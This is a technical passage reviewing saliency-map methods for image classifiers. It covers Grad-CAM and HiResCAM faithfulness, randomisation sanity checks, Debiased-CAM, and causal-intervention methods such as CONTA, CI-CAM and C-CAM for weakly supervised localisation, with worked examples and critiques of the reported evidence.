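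Grad-CAM's score of 22.7 is well below that of a uniform map. A map that scores exactly 22.7 has about 5% of its total squared value in the blind region. The test images are also deliberately hard, because the lower animal activates the same feature maps as the upper one and a shared weight then brightens both. A photograph with an animal above and plain grass below might give a much lower score. The result shows that the error survives training in a working classifier, but not how common it is in everyday use.

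### When HiResCAM's guarantee holds

HiResCAM was certain to score zero. The gradient is exactly zero at every cell in the bottom nine rows, so any method that multiplies by the gradient cell by cell will produce zero there. LayerCAM, which the experiment did not include, would do the same.

The general guarantee is stronger but covers fewer networks. If a network ends in one fully connected layer, and one applies HiResCAM to the last convolutional layer, the class score is

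S = b + Σᵢⱼ Σₖ wₖ(i, j) Aₖ(i, j)

with a constant b and a separate weight wₖ(i, j) for each cell. The gradient at a cell is that weight, so HiResCAM before the ReLU consists of the terms of this sum, sorted by position. If the network averages its feature maps before the final layer, all the weights within a map are equal, and HiResCAM gives the same heatmap as Grad-CAM. Draelos and Carin list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as networks of this kind. For these popular classifiers, at the last convolutional layer, there is no shared-weight error to repair.

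The guarantee does not hold for any other network, including those with several fully connected layers. The blind VGG network has three, so HiResCAM may misstate the relative importance of the rows with nonzero weights, though it is certain to be right about the rows with zero weights.

A small change to the two-cell example shows why. Suppose the later layers add the two cells but cap the total at 6, which two layers with a ReLU between them can do. The cells add up to 8, so the score is 6, and a slight change in either cell doesn't change it. Both gradients are therefore zero, and the HiResCAM map is blank. Yet removing the top cell lowers the score to 5, and removing the bottom cell lowers it to 3.

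The Shapley value, from game theory, is one way to divide the credit in such a case. It adds the cells one at a time in every possible order and averages each cell's gain. When the top cell goes first, both cells add 3, and when the bottom cell goes first, it adds 5 and the top cell adds 1. The Shapley values are therefore 2 for the top cell and 4 for the bottom, which add up to the score of 6. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) proves that HiResCAM equals the Shapley value if one replaces the later layers with a straight-line approximation around the current image. The approximation is exact for a single fully connected layer, but it fails in the capped example because the score is flat at that point.

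Cai also gives a reason to keep Grad-CAM's averaging. Gradients in deep networks can be noisy or close to zero, while the feature maps reliably preserve the layout of the image. Averaging over many cells reduces sensitivity to noise, but the result no longer matches the Shapley value. This could favour Grad-CAM in a network with many later layers, where HiResCAM's guarantee does not apply anyway. The argument does not hold when only a single fully connected layer follows, because the gradients are then the layer's weights and contain no noise.

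The choice of layer matters for the same reason. Earlier layers have finer grids, but more convolutions and ReLUs lie between them and the score, so a HiResCAM map made at an earlier layer is not guaranteed to be faithful, even if the network ends in a single fully connected layer. As of 2026, Eshghi and colleagues still find no weighting rule that guarantees faithfulness, gives high resolution, takes little computation and works on any model.

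Even where the guarantee holds, it applies to cells rather than pixels, and a cell's receptive field can extend into parts of the image that the map leaves dark. In the blind VGG network, the enlarged HiResCAM map is dark over the bottom 61% of the image, but only 24% of the image has no influence on the score. The other 37% can affect the score through the receptive fields of cells higher up. If the network used a caption in that strip as a spurious cue, HiResCAM would leave the caption dark.

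### What the repair costs in appearance

HiResCAM maps tend to look worse than Grad-CAM maps. Draelos and Carin trained variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 on the PASCAL VOC photographs, removing the final averaging so that the two methods could differ. They showed crowd workers 250 pairs of ResNet maps side by side, without identifying the methods, and collected five answers to each question about a pair. In 18 of the 20 object classes, workers more often chose the Grad-CAM map as more focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of answers chose Grad-CAM, 13% chose HiResCAM, and the rest called the maps equal. Workers also found the Grad-CAM maps smoother in all 20 classes and bigger in 16.

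Overlap with object masks gave a similar result. With the best threshold chosen separately for each method and class, Grad-CAM's average IoU was 31.8% against 29.1% for HiResCAM on the ResNet variant, and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet variant. Because these networks end in one fully connected layer, HiResCAM correctly shows which cells raised the score. Grad-CAM is therefore more plausible but less faithful here, and someone choosing between the two by eye or by IoU would probably pick the wrong one for explaining the network. Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM may exaggerate feature maps that happen to cover more of the object, which they accept can be useful for outlining objects.

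### Why the randomisation check misses the error

Papers often defend Grad-CAM by pointing out that it passes a well-known sanity check. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and made a new map at each stage. A map that hardly changes once all the weights are random cannot explain what the network learned. The researchers also trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

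Grad-CAM passed both tests because its maps changed. Guided Backpropagation, which traces the gradient back to the pixels and discards negative values on the way, produced nearly the same maps after randomisation as before. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's. Both methods' maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained network. These failures matter because an outline of a bird seems to explain the answer "bird" even when the network's weights are random.

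But the check only tests whether a map depends on the weights, and Grad-CAM can depend on them in the wrong way. Suppose randomisation changes the later weights in the two-cell example from 1 and 0 to −0.8 and 0.2. Their average is then −0.3, so both cells of the map fall below zero and the heatmap goes blank. Grad-CAM passes because the map changed, even though the original map was brightest on the unused cell. Exposing the error would require changing the weights without changing their average, which randomisation almost never does. Swapping the 1 and the 0, for example, would make the network use the opposite cell but leave the Grad-CAM map the same.

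The blind-region experiment confirms that a method can pass the check for sensitivity to the weights and still mark regions the network cannot use. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau mention alongside their own results that Grad-CAM passed the check. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review of tests for explanations, calls sensitivity to the weights "a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness". Adebayo and colleagues themselves presented the tests as a way to rule methods out.

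A poor score on the randomisation check should also be interpreted with care. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that maps of pure noise do very well on the check, because two noise maps have little in common. A faithful map should keep some of its structure while the lower layers are still intact. If those layers do not respond to a smooth lake surface, no later layer can use it, so the lake should stay dark in the map both before and after the later layers are randomised. Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient when they covered parts of the image, although it did much worse on the randomisation check. They advise against ranking methods by the check alone.

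Researchers still use the randomisation test as supporting evidence. Mandal and colleagues report that their Grad-CAM maps of diseased leaves became almost uniform after they randomised the last part of the network. The original maps therefore probably did not merely trace the leaf's outline, but this result is not evidence that the network used the part of the leaf they highlighted.

### What follows for a bright background

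The shared weight is therefore one reason a map can highlight the background even when the network doesn't rely on a shortcut. Draelos and Carin show two chest CT scans in which Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall as the basis for detecting a lung abnormality, while HiResCAM, applied to the same network and scans, highlighted the lungs. A doctor who had only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected the network for using the wrong organ. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such false alarms occur, but studies with planted cues can count them.

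Correcting the map is legitimate here because the network does not use the region that the correction darkens. The correction uses the network's own weights and makes no assumption about where the object is, so it can also move the bright area away from the object. In one of Draelos and Carin's photographs, Grad-CAM highlights only a potted plant, while HiResCAM shows that other parts of the picture also raised the "potted plant" score. Grad-CAM hid this possible reliance on the surroundings because it applies the same weight to every position in a feature map. A method that always darkens the background could not have revealed it. Some contrastive methods subtract one class's Grad-CAM map from another's, but this does not remove the error, because the difference still has one weight per feature map.

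If a map highlights the background, a reader can begin by checking the network's final layers. If the network averages its feature maps before a single final layer, and the map comes from the last convolutional layer, then the bright cells did raise the score and the shared weight did not cause the highlighting. The pixels under those cells may still not be responsible, because a cell over the snow can have the dog in its receptive field. A removal test on the photograph itself is therefore still necessary.

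## Restoring the clean-image map when the image is degraded

A map can also shift to the background because the photograph is poor. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, give the example of a picture of a man and a fish. The Grad-CAM map for "fish" covers the fish when the picture is sharp, but the same network's map covers the man when the picture is blurred. Debiased-CAM is their method for moving the bright area back onto the fish. The "bias" in its name means error in the image, such as blur or a colour cast, rather than a spurious cue.

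The map that covers the man may be correct. Zhang and colleagues accept that it "represents what the CNN considers important in a biased image" (a CNN is a convolutional neural network). They object that it departs from what people expect and makes the answer harder to check. Debiased-CAM trains a new network instead of redrawing this map. The new maps explain the new network's answers, so they don't help someone who keeps using the old one.

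### A map as a training target

The method needs two versions of each photograph, one clean and one degraded. The researchers make the degraded version themselves by blurring, tinting or darkening the clean one. They train a network on the clean photographs and store its Grad-CAM map for each of them. Then they train another network, the debiased network, on the degraded versions. It has to name the class, produce a map like the stored one and estimate how strong the degradation is. The combined loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

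L = L_y(y, ŷ) + ω_M L_M(T, M) + ω_b L_b(b, b̂)

The classification loss L_y is small when the network's prediction ŷ gives the correct class y a high probability. The map loss L_M is the average squared difference between the stored clean-image map T and the debiased network's map M. The last term, L_b, is the squared difference between the true level of degradation b and the network's estimate b̂. The constants ω_M and ω_b are the weights on L_M and L_b. The clean-trained network supplies the target maps, so nobody has to mark objects by hand.

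Getting the map loss to affect the network's weights is difficult because Grad-CAM is normally calculated separately, after training. Zhang and colleagues build the calculation into the network as three extra layers, one each for the gradients, the averaged weights and the final map. An additional input specifies the class to explain, which is the correct class during training and any class the user chooses afterwards. The training algorithm can then calculate how a small change in an earlier weight would change the map. Since Grad-CAM already contains a gradient, this means taking the gradient of a gradient.

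The three layers have no weights of their own. Training can improve the map only by changing the network's feature maps or how its later layers use them, and either change also affects the network's prediction. The result is therefore a Grad-CAM map of the debiased network rather than the output of a separate module trained to produce maps.

The map still only approximates what the network uses, because fully connected layers lie between the feature maps and the output. It also explains the class probability rather than the score before the softmax, so it doesn't highlight a cue that raises every class's score equally, like the snow in the dog-and-wolf example.

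Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2020), in *Debiased-CAM for bias-agnostic faithful visual explanations of deep convolutional networks*, an earlier version of the work, test whether the extra layers matter by comparing the full method with a simpler one that adds the map loss but leaves Grad-CAM outside the network. Under the strongest blur in their first experiment, the full method raised the maps' similarity to the clean-image maps by 71%, the simpler one by 42%, and training without any map loss by 21%. The 42% gain is puzzling because the researchers say the map loss in the simpler method has a gradient of zero, and such a loss cannot change the training. The simpler method should then have done no better than training without a map loss, so the description probably leaves something out.

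The network estimates the degradation level because the blur in each new picture is not known in advance. During training, each photograph gets a random level of degradation. Networks trained at one fixed level did best at that level and worse at others. It is unclear how much the estimate itself contributes, because every mixed-level network trained with a map loss was also trained with a loss for estimating the level.

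### The simulation studies

The researchers score a map by its Pearson correlation with the clean-trained network's map of the clean photograph. With m and t for the averages of M and T, it is

r = Σᵢⱼ (M(i, j) − m)(T(i, j) − t) / √( Σᵢⱼ (M(i, j) − m)² · Σᵢⱼ (T(i, j) − t)² )

The correlation is 1 when the two maps have the same pattern, whatever their overall brightness, and 0 when they have no linear relation. It is negative when one map tends to be dark where the other is bright. In the dog-and-snow example, the original map, with 2 on the dog and 3 on the snow, has a correlation of 0.33 with a map that shows only the dog. Zhang and colleagues call this measure "CAM Faithfulness". "Similarity to the clean map" describes it better, because it compares the map with another network's map, not with the model being explained.

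There were five studies:

- The first used ImageNette, a set of 13,395 photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with blur. The blur replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its surroundings, and its strength σ is the spread of that average in pixels. It went up to 32 on pictures scaled to at most 1,000 pixels a side.
- The second applied the same blur to 44,902 pictures from wearable cameras, which the network had to sort into 21 daily activities. People may blur such pictures deliberately to protect privacy.
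- In the third, the network wrote captions for blurred photographs from COCO, a collection of 123,287 images.
- The fourth returned to the wearable cameras but shifted the colour temperature by up to 5,400 kelvin towards orange or blue.
- The fifth asked for attributes of outdoor scenes, such as "snowy", and blended daytime pictures with night-time ones.

The most important comparison is with ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training on degraded images with the classification loss alone. The table gives results from the 2020 version, which covers the first four studies. Each figure is the change in performance from the clean-trained network to a network trained on mixed degradation levels, with both tested on the same images at the strongest degradation. Performance is the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) or, for captions, a score for matching four-word sequences.

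| Task and degradation | Fine-tuned: performance | Fine-tuned: similarity to clean map | Debiased: performance | Debiased: similarity to clean map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, blur | +29% | +20% | +45% | +63% |
| Activities, blur | +140% | +44% | +302% | +181% |
| Captions, blur | +38% | +124% | +41% | +207% |
| Activities, orange shift | +1% | −5% | +7% | +6% |
| Activities, blue shift | −1% | −12% | +5% | −2% |

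With blur, fine-tuning restored the answers better than the maps in both classification tasks, most clearly for activities. With colour shifts, it barely changed performance and made the maps less similar to the clean ones. Captions are the exception, but the correlations there were low for every network, so even a large percentage gain leaves a poor match. The percentages for performance and similarity also use different scales, so they can only be compared roughly.

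In one example from the day-and-night study, where night made up 80% of the blend, the clean-trained network's confidence was only 0.032. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.926, but the fine-tuned network's map had a correlation of just 0.630 with the daytime map. The debiased network was about as confident, at 0.909, and its map had a correlation of 0.826.

The debiased network did better than the fine-tuned one in every row of the table. The networks trained at a single level don't estimate the level, so comparing them isolates the effect of the map loss. On activities under the strongest blur, adding the map loss raised the gain in performance from 22% to 267% and the gain in similarity from 15% to 229%. This is strong evidence that the map loss matters, but the size of the effect depends on a weak baseline. Fine-tuning on mixed levels gained 140% in performance on the same pictures, compared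 with 22% from fine-tuning at the strongest level alone.

Zhang and colleagues also write that debiasing improved the maps under colour shifts, but their figures support this only for strong orange shifts. For blue shifts and the mildest orange one, the mixed-level debiased network's maps were 2% to 4% less similar to the clean maps than the clean-trained network's were. In those cases, the main effect of the map loss was to prevent most of the harm that fine-tuning did. In the activity study with blur, debiasing also reduced map similarity by 14% and performance by 4% on clean, unblurred pictures.

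The object study probably overstates how well all the networks perform. They started from Inception v3, a standard classifier, already trained on ImageNet, the source of the ten classes, so the network had probably seen many of the test photographs in clean form. The researchers give this pretraining as the reason for the perfect score on unblurred pictures. The wearable-camera results do not have this problem, but their blur and colour shifts are also artificial, and real motion blur may behave differently.

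### A different map or a wrong map

One result from the colour study shows why similarity to the clean map is not the same as faithfulness. On pictures with neutral colours, a network fine-tuned on mixed colour shifts performed within 1% of the clean-trained network, yet the correlation between the two networks' maps averaged 0.84. The clean-trained network scores 1 on these pictures by definition, because its map is compared with itself.

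The pictures were not degraded, so degradation cannot explain the difference. Fine-tuning had changed the network, which may well have used other parts of the scene afterwards. Its map could have shown this correctly and still lost 16% of its "faithfulness". Similarly, a network might learn to recognise a blurred church from its outline instead of the crosses on its roof, and an accurate map would then have to differ from the clean-image map.

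The simulation studies measured only performance and similarity, and did not include a removal test on the degraded photographs, which could show whether the debiased maps are faithful. The performance gains are indirect evidence that the map loss changed what the network uses, since a purely cosmetic change to the map would not improve the answers, but they do not identify the regions it now uses. The target maps also carry information from the clean photographs, which the fine-tuned network never received, and this information could help the network in several ways.

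### When the clean map is the wrong target

The method treats the clean-trained network's map as the right answer, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that clean-image maps are correct and "serve as a good oracle". This assumption holds only if Grad-CAM describes the clean-trained network accurately and that network relies on the right part of the picture, and clean images don't guarantee either condition.

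The dog-and-snow network shows what happens when a network relies on a spurious cue. If snow adds nothing to any other class's score and the maps are plain CAMs, the clean photograph gives a target of 2 on the dog and 3 on the snow. Training on the blurred version could produce either of two networks, both with a "dog" score of 1.25 and the same level estimate.

| Debiased network | Its map (dog, snow) | Map loss | Similarity to the clean map |
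|---|---|---|---|
| Still relies on the snow | 2, 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Relies only on the dog | 5, 0 | 4.5 | 0.33 |

The classification loss is the same for both networks, but the map loss is lower for the one that relies on the snow, so training would push the sound network back towards that cue. The evaluation would not reveal the problem, because it uses the same faulty map as its reference and the snow-reliant network would score perfectly. Performance on test pictures might not reveal it either if most of the dogs in them also stand in snow.

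The fish photograph is a more realistic example of the risk. Its clean map correctly covers the fish, but the map shifts to the man when the photograph is blurred, which suggests that the network may have learned to associate people with this class. If many training pictures of fish include an angler, his hands would help predict the label, and the clean maps for some of those pictures could highlight the hands. The debiased network would then learn to highlight and use the hands in blurred pictures too. Covering the man in the sharp photograph would test whether the network has this association.

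The same mechanism helps if the clean-trained network uses the right features. Suppose a network uses the dog in sharp pictures but relies on the snow when blur hides the fur. The degradation has caused this shortcut, and training the debiased network to match the clean map encourages it to use what remains of the dog. Anyone using Debiased-CAM should therefore run removal tests on the clean-trained network and correct any reliance on a spurious cue before making the target maps.

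Eshghi and colleagues credit Debiased-CAM and other methods with shifting the goal from a sharper heatmap to "the right heatmap". For Debiased-CAM, this is true only if the clean map is right. If the clean map covers both a duck and the water around it, the debiased network learns to highlight both.

### What the participants judged

Two user studies tested whether people find the debiased maps better. The researchers picked ten ImageNette photographs, one per class, and compared three kinds of map: the clean-trained network's map of the sharp photograph (the clean map), its map of the blurred photograph (the blurred map), and the debiased network's map of the blurred photograph (the debiased map). The blur was absent, weak (σ = 16) or strong (σ = 32).

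The choice of photographs favoured the method. According to the 2020 version, the clean maps had to represent their labels well, since "debiasing towards untruthful CAMs is futile". The blurred maps had to be visibly off target under strong blur, and the debiased maps had to lie roughly between the two. These criteria make sense for testing whether people notice such differences, but they exclude cases where the clean map is wrong, so the studies cannot measure how often debiasing helps on ordinary photographs.

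In the first study, 32 people recruited online marked the most important parts of each sharp photograph on a five-by-five grid. They then saw the photograph at a random level of blur with the three maps side by side, unnamed and in random order, and rated from 1 to 10 how well each map represented the label. On blurred photographs, the clean maps averaged 7.83, the debiased maps between 6.00 and 7.21 depending on the blur, and the blurred maps between 3.05 and 4.98. Zhang and colleagues also computed the correlation between each map and the cells that the participant had marked. The correlation for the debiased maps was 69% to 79% of that for the clean maps, compared with 21% to 44% for the blurred maps.

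The differences are large, and people clearly preferred the debiased maps to the blurred ones, but both measures assess plausibility. Participants marked where they would look to recognise a fish or a church, without knowing what either network used. Their written reasons concerned whether a map covered the main object, avoided other objects and had the right size and shape. One participant praised a map of a golf ball because it "perfectly captures the shape of the ball", praise that a map drawn by hand round the ball would also have earned.

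The second study was closer to actual use. In the 2020 version, Zhang and colleagues report that 171 new participants passed the screening questions, and that they later excluded seven who mislabelled most of the sharp pictures they saw. Each participant saw seven of the ten photographs, with one map at a time. They first saw the blurred picture with its label and map, and distributed balls among ten possible labels to show how likely they thought each was. They also rated the map for truthfulness and helpfulness, and repeated the ratings after seeing the sharp picture.

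Without blur, almost everyone chose the right label (99.8%), so a map could hardly improve accuracy. Under strong blur, 80.0% of the answers were right, and the type of map made no clear difference. Under weak blur, the debiased map reduced wrong answers from 16.8% to 6.8% compared with the blurred map, and raised participants' confidence in the right label from 77.2% to 85.4%.

The statistical support for this benefit is weaker than the drop in errors suggests. If the type of map had no effect on correct labels, an overall difference at least as large as the one observed would occur about 4% of the time (p = 0.039). This misses the threshold of p < 0.001, which the researchers set because they made many comparisons. The test for whether the effect depends on the level of blur was also not significant. The improvement under weak blur is plausible, but a larger study is needed to confirm it.

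The effects on the ratings were much clearer (p < 0.0001), even where the maps didn't improve labelling. Under strong blur, where participants labelled the pictures no better with the debiased maps, they still rated those maps 0.55 for helpfulness on a scale from −3 to 3, and the blurred maps −0.52. Helpfulness ratings are therefore poor evidence that a map helps people label pictures. One participant thought that a misleading map "helps make a blurry picture more clear", and realised only after seeing the sharp picture that the map highlighted the wrong place.

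The study also left out wrong predictions, where checking matters most. The researchers showed the map for the correct label even when the network predicted a different one, because they were not studying how people find errors. Participants apparently had no wrong labels to reject, so anything that made them more willing to accept the label on the screen would have improved their results. Under the strongest blur, the clean-trained network classified the fish photograph as "dog". The study could not measure whether a convincing map for "dog" would have helped people notice the mistake or persuaded them to accept it.

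## Removing background and shared features from the map

A sharp photograph can also produce a map that covers both a duck and the water around it. This causes errors in weakly supervised localisation and segmentation, which require a box round an object or its exact outline. The training pictures for these tasks have only class labels, so researchers use CAMs in place of boxes and outlines. Most methods for removing background from CAMs come from these two fields, and researchers claim that several find the pixels that cause the label.

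### Why maps spill onto the context

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Intervention for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, describe the usual procedure for segmentation. Researchers train a classifier on class labels, keep the brightest areas of its CAMs as seeds, expand the seeds into full outlines, and train a segmentation network on these outlines as if people had drawn them. This saves a lot of labeling time, because tagging a picture takes a few seconds, while outlining everything in a 500 × 500 pixel photograph takes about an hour and a half.

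The segmentation network also learns the mistakes in the outlines. If most horses in the training pictures have riders, the outline of a horse may include the rider's leg. The outline of a sofa may include the floor for the same reason. The outline of a car leaves out the windows, because they reflect different surroundings in each picture and the classifier relies on the wheels instead.

IoU rises when a map covers more of the object or marks less of the background. Suppose a bird fills 40 cells and the map marks 16 of them and nothing else, for an IoU of 0.4. A method that marks 24 of the bird's cells raises the IoU to 0.6 without removing any background. A higher IoU is therefore weak evidence that a method has separated an object from its context.

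### Confounding and the backdoor adjustment

A confounder is something that influences two quantities and so creates an association between them. Suppose 100 photographs come from harbours and 100 from parks, and we want to know whether a gull in the picture makes the label "boat" more likely.

| Context | Photographs with a gull | Of these, labeled "boat" | Photographs without a gull | Of these, labeled "boat" |
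|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Park | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| Total | 100 | 74 (74%) | 100 | 26 (26%) |

Overall, 74% of the pictures with a gull show a boat, compared with 26% of those without one. Within each context, however, boats are equally common with and without a gull. The association exists because harbours have both gulls and boats. A classifier trained on these pictures could still give gulls a positive weight for "boat", and its CAM would then highlight them.

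The backdoor adjustment, a formula from the theory of causal inference, removes such an association by averaging over the contexts with fixed weights:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_c P(Y | X, c) P(c)

Y is the label, X is the presence or absence of a gull, and c is the context. do(X) means that someone sets X instead of observing it, for instance by adding gulls to pictures at random. The ordinary probability P(Y | X) weights each context by P(c | X), which is 0.8 for harbours and 0.2 for parks when there is a gull. The adjustment weights each context by P(c), which is 0.5 for both. With a gull, it gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%, and the result without one is also 50%, so the gull has no effect on the label.

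### CONTA: average masks as contexts

Training pictures for segmentation have no labels for "harbour" or "park". CONTA (short for Context Adjustment), the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses average masks instead. It takes the outlines that the segmentation network predicts for all the training pictures of a class and averages them cell by cell. The result is a blurred silhouette of where things usually are in pictures of horses, for example. Each class supplies one such context, and all contexts have the same probability. CONTA then repeats a cycle of four steps:

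1. Train the classifier on the pictures and their class labels.
2. Compute its CAMs and expand the bright areas into outlines.
3. Train the segmentation network on those outlines.
4. Average the network's predictions for each class, combine the averages into one mask per picture, and give this mask to the classifier as an extra input in the next round.

With n classes and an average mask cᵢ for class i, the combined mask for a picture is

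M = Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ P(cᵢ), with P(cᵢ) = 1/n

The weight αᵢ depends on how well the picture's predicted mask matches cᵢ, as measured by a learned comparison. The exact adjustment would run the classifier once per context and average the resulting probabilities. CONTA averages the contexts first and runs the classifier once, which is faster but only approximately equivalent.

Zhang and colleagues added CONTA to four existing segmentation methods and tested them on PASCAL VOC 2012. On average, IoU rose by 0.9 percentage points for the CAMs and by 2.0 points for both the expanded outlines and the final segmentation. The best final result rose from 64.3% to 66.1%, the highest among the methods compared in 2020. The same type of segmentation network reached 80.8% when trained on hand-drawn outlines. On COCO, which has more classes and more complex scenes, the best result rose from 32.6% to 33.4%.

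Giving the classifier an outline of the object is not enough to produce the benefit. When the researchers gave it the picture's predicted segmentation mask instead of the combined mask, the final result was 64.0%, slightly worse than without CONTA. But the experiments did not try averages over randomly chosen pictures, so they don't show whether the benefit depends on the classes' contexts or whether any blurred mask would work.

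### CI-CAM: a pool of past maps

*Improving Weakly-supervised Object Localization via Causal Intervention* (Shao, Ye and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to drawing boxes around objects. Its method, CI-CAM, keeps a "context pool" with one map per class, updated during training, and needs no separate segmentation network. A first classifier predicts the class, and CI-CAM adds a small fraction of that class's CAM to the class's entry in the pool. It then strengthens the picture's feature maps where the entry is bright, and a second classifier computes the final class and CAM from these strengthened maps.

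The derivation of CI-CAM averages over the contexts of all classes, as the backdoor adjustment requires, but the formula for strengthening the feature maps uses only the entry for the guessed class. If the first classifier labels a picture as a duck, the formula combines it with the duck context alone. In the gull example, this would mean using the harbour row and ignoring the park row. The entry is also built up from the network's own CAMs, so if those regularly cover the water below the duck, the pool strengthens that area too.

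The main test used CUB-200-2011, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. A result counts as correct if both the species and the box are right. CI-CAM raised this accuracy from 52.54% to 58.39%, a gain of 5.85 points. A version with two classifiers but no pool reached 57.16%, so most of the gain came from the second classifier. The pool added the remaining 1.23 points. Changing only the pool's update rate moved the accuracy between 57.90% and 59.23%, a range about as large as the pool's contribution. On ILSVRC, the total gain was 0.16 points, which Shao and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of backgrounds in that collection.

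Another reason for caution is that the training and test settings evidently affect this score more than the context pool does. *Knowledge-guided Causal Intervention for Weakly-supervised Object Localization* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2023), a later extension, retrained the baseline method, also with VGG16 and without any causal component, and reached 65.6% on the birds. That is 13 points more than the baseline scored in the 2021 paper and 7 points more than CI-CAM had achieved. The later experiments varied the training pictures more and cropped the test pictures to their centre. A bird fills more of a cropped picture, which may make a loose box more likely to count as correct.

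### Counterfactual co-occurring learning: exchanging the backgrounds

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Co-occurring Learning for Bias Mitigation in Weakly-supervised Object Localization*, object that CONTA and CI-CAM work only if every relevant confounder has been measured. Their method separates each picture's features into foreground and background, then combines the foreground of one picture with the backgrounds of others. A batch of 12 pictures yields 144 combinations. Each combination keeps the label of its foreground, so a fish combined with the sky is still labeled "fish". Training on these combinations should teach the network to ignore the background. The method combines pooled features, so it doesn't need to generate new images.

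Deciding what counts as foreground is difficult without an outline. Two small convolutional layers compute the foreground features, and subtracting them leaves the background. A training loss pushes the foreground features to point in the same direction as the classifier's weights for the correct class, and the background features to be at right angles to the weights of every class.

This definition can fail if the classifier already relies on a spurious cue. In the dog-and-snow network, the pooled features are 1 for dog and 0.5 for snow, and the weights for "dog" are 0.5 and 1.5. If "dog" is the only class, the separation that meets both conditions exactly is the following:

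| | Dog feature | Snow feature | Contribution to the "dog" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Foreground" | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| "Background" | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Whole picture | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The "foreground" contains more snow than dog, and it accounts for the entire score. Combining it with another picture's background leaves the score at 1.25, because that background is also at right angles to the weights. Swapping backgrounds therefore doesn't train the network to stop using the snow. In practice the weights change during training and the loss enforces the angles only approximately, so this example shows how the method could fail, not that it failed this way in the experiments.

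With VGG16, accuracy on birds rose from 68.5% to 74.1%. Exchanging backgrounds accounted for 5.2 points of this gain, and the loss that separates foreground from background added only 0.4. The exchange may therefore work partly as general data augmentation. On ILSVRC, accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.1%. Shao and colleagues also tested the method on OpenImages30k, which has outlines instead of boxes, so maps can be scored pixel by pixel. The method scored 65.4, compared with 63.2 for plain CAM and 64.6 for the best competing method.

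### C-CAM: organs that always appear together

Context is harder to separate in medical scans. Some street scenes have cars and some don't, but nearly every abdominal scan shows the liver, the spleen and both kidneys, so the class labels give a classifier little information about which organ is which. *C-CAM* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with two additions to CAM. In one of these, the category-causality chain, C-CAM averages coarse outlines over the training set and gives the classifier a mask derived from them, as CONTA does.

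The second addition, the anatomy-causality chain, is simpler. For each organ, it makes a grid with a 1 wherever the average outline is above zero and a 0 elsewhere, then multiplies the CAM by this grid. The CAM for the left kidney is therefore zero wherever none of the coarse outlines included a left kidney.

The researchers scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap of two areas divided by the sum of their sizes. On CHAOS, a set of abdominal scans, the anatomy step alone raised the score from 52.17% to 70.47%. Adding the category step raised it to 75.88%, and a separate refinement of the outlines raised it to 78.15%. The complete method also raised the scores for prostate scans (from 69.45% to 77.26%) and heart scans (from 72.01% to 80.34%).

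These are the largest gains among the four methods, probably because organs have fairly constant positions, so knowing where an organ usually lies helps greatly in outlining it. But the anatomy step hides every part of the map outside that usual position, even if the classifier relied on that part in the scan at hand. It doesn't identify what caused the classifier's answer, so a map used as an explanation can lose real evidence of bias and falsely reassure the reader.

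### Whether average masks identify a cause

The backdoor adjustment gives a causal effect only if the contexts account for all the confounding between X and Y, and CONTA's average masks probably don't. None of PASCAL VOC's 20 object classes is water, so CONTA has no "water" context. Its average mask for "boat" records where things are in pictures of boats but not what surrounds them. A boat on a lake and a boat on a trailer can have the same outline, so grouping pictures by their masks would put these two together and leave the association between boats and water unchanged.

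Each context must also occur with each value of X. If no park picture in the gull example had included a gull, the formula would need the proportion of boats among park pictures with gulls, which would be unknown. A training set in which every boat is on water also doesn't show how boats on land would be labelled. Giving all contexts the same probability doesn't fill this gap, because the network's predictions for boats on land would still be guesses.

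The context must also not be a result of X. CONTA, CI-CAM and C-CAM all compute their contexts from the outputs of networks that have processed the pictures. If the first CAMs include water, the first average masks can include it too. CONTA's outlines can be wrong even if its cycle is certain to converge, as Zhang and colleagues argue. They name the approximation of the contexts as the method's main limitation and describe the problem as "ill-posed", meaning that the data do not determine a single answer.

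A more basic problem is that X in CONTA is the whole picture, which already contains both the boat and the water. An intervention that sets all the pixels at once cannot show which of them matter. People also label a picture by looking at it, so once the picture is fixed, the context gives no further information about whether it contains a boat. P(Y | X, c) then equals P(Y | X) for every context, and the adjustment changes nothing. Zhang and colleagues avoid this conclusion by assuming that the context also affects the label through the picture's layout. Their evidence is that trained networks pick up context in their later layers, but this is a fact about the networks' predictions and doesn't show that context affects the true labels.

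Counterfactual co-occurring learning is a better formulation of the question, because its X is the foreground alone. Its derivation assumes that foreground and background are independent. This is false of the original data, or there would be no bias to remove, but it is true of pictures whose backgrounds have been swapped at random. The causal claim would therefore be sound if the foreground features contained only the object, but the dog-and-snow calculation shows that the method's conditions don't guarantee this. Editing the backgrounds of training pictures is a more direct way to swap them, since an editor can see what has changed.

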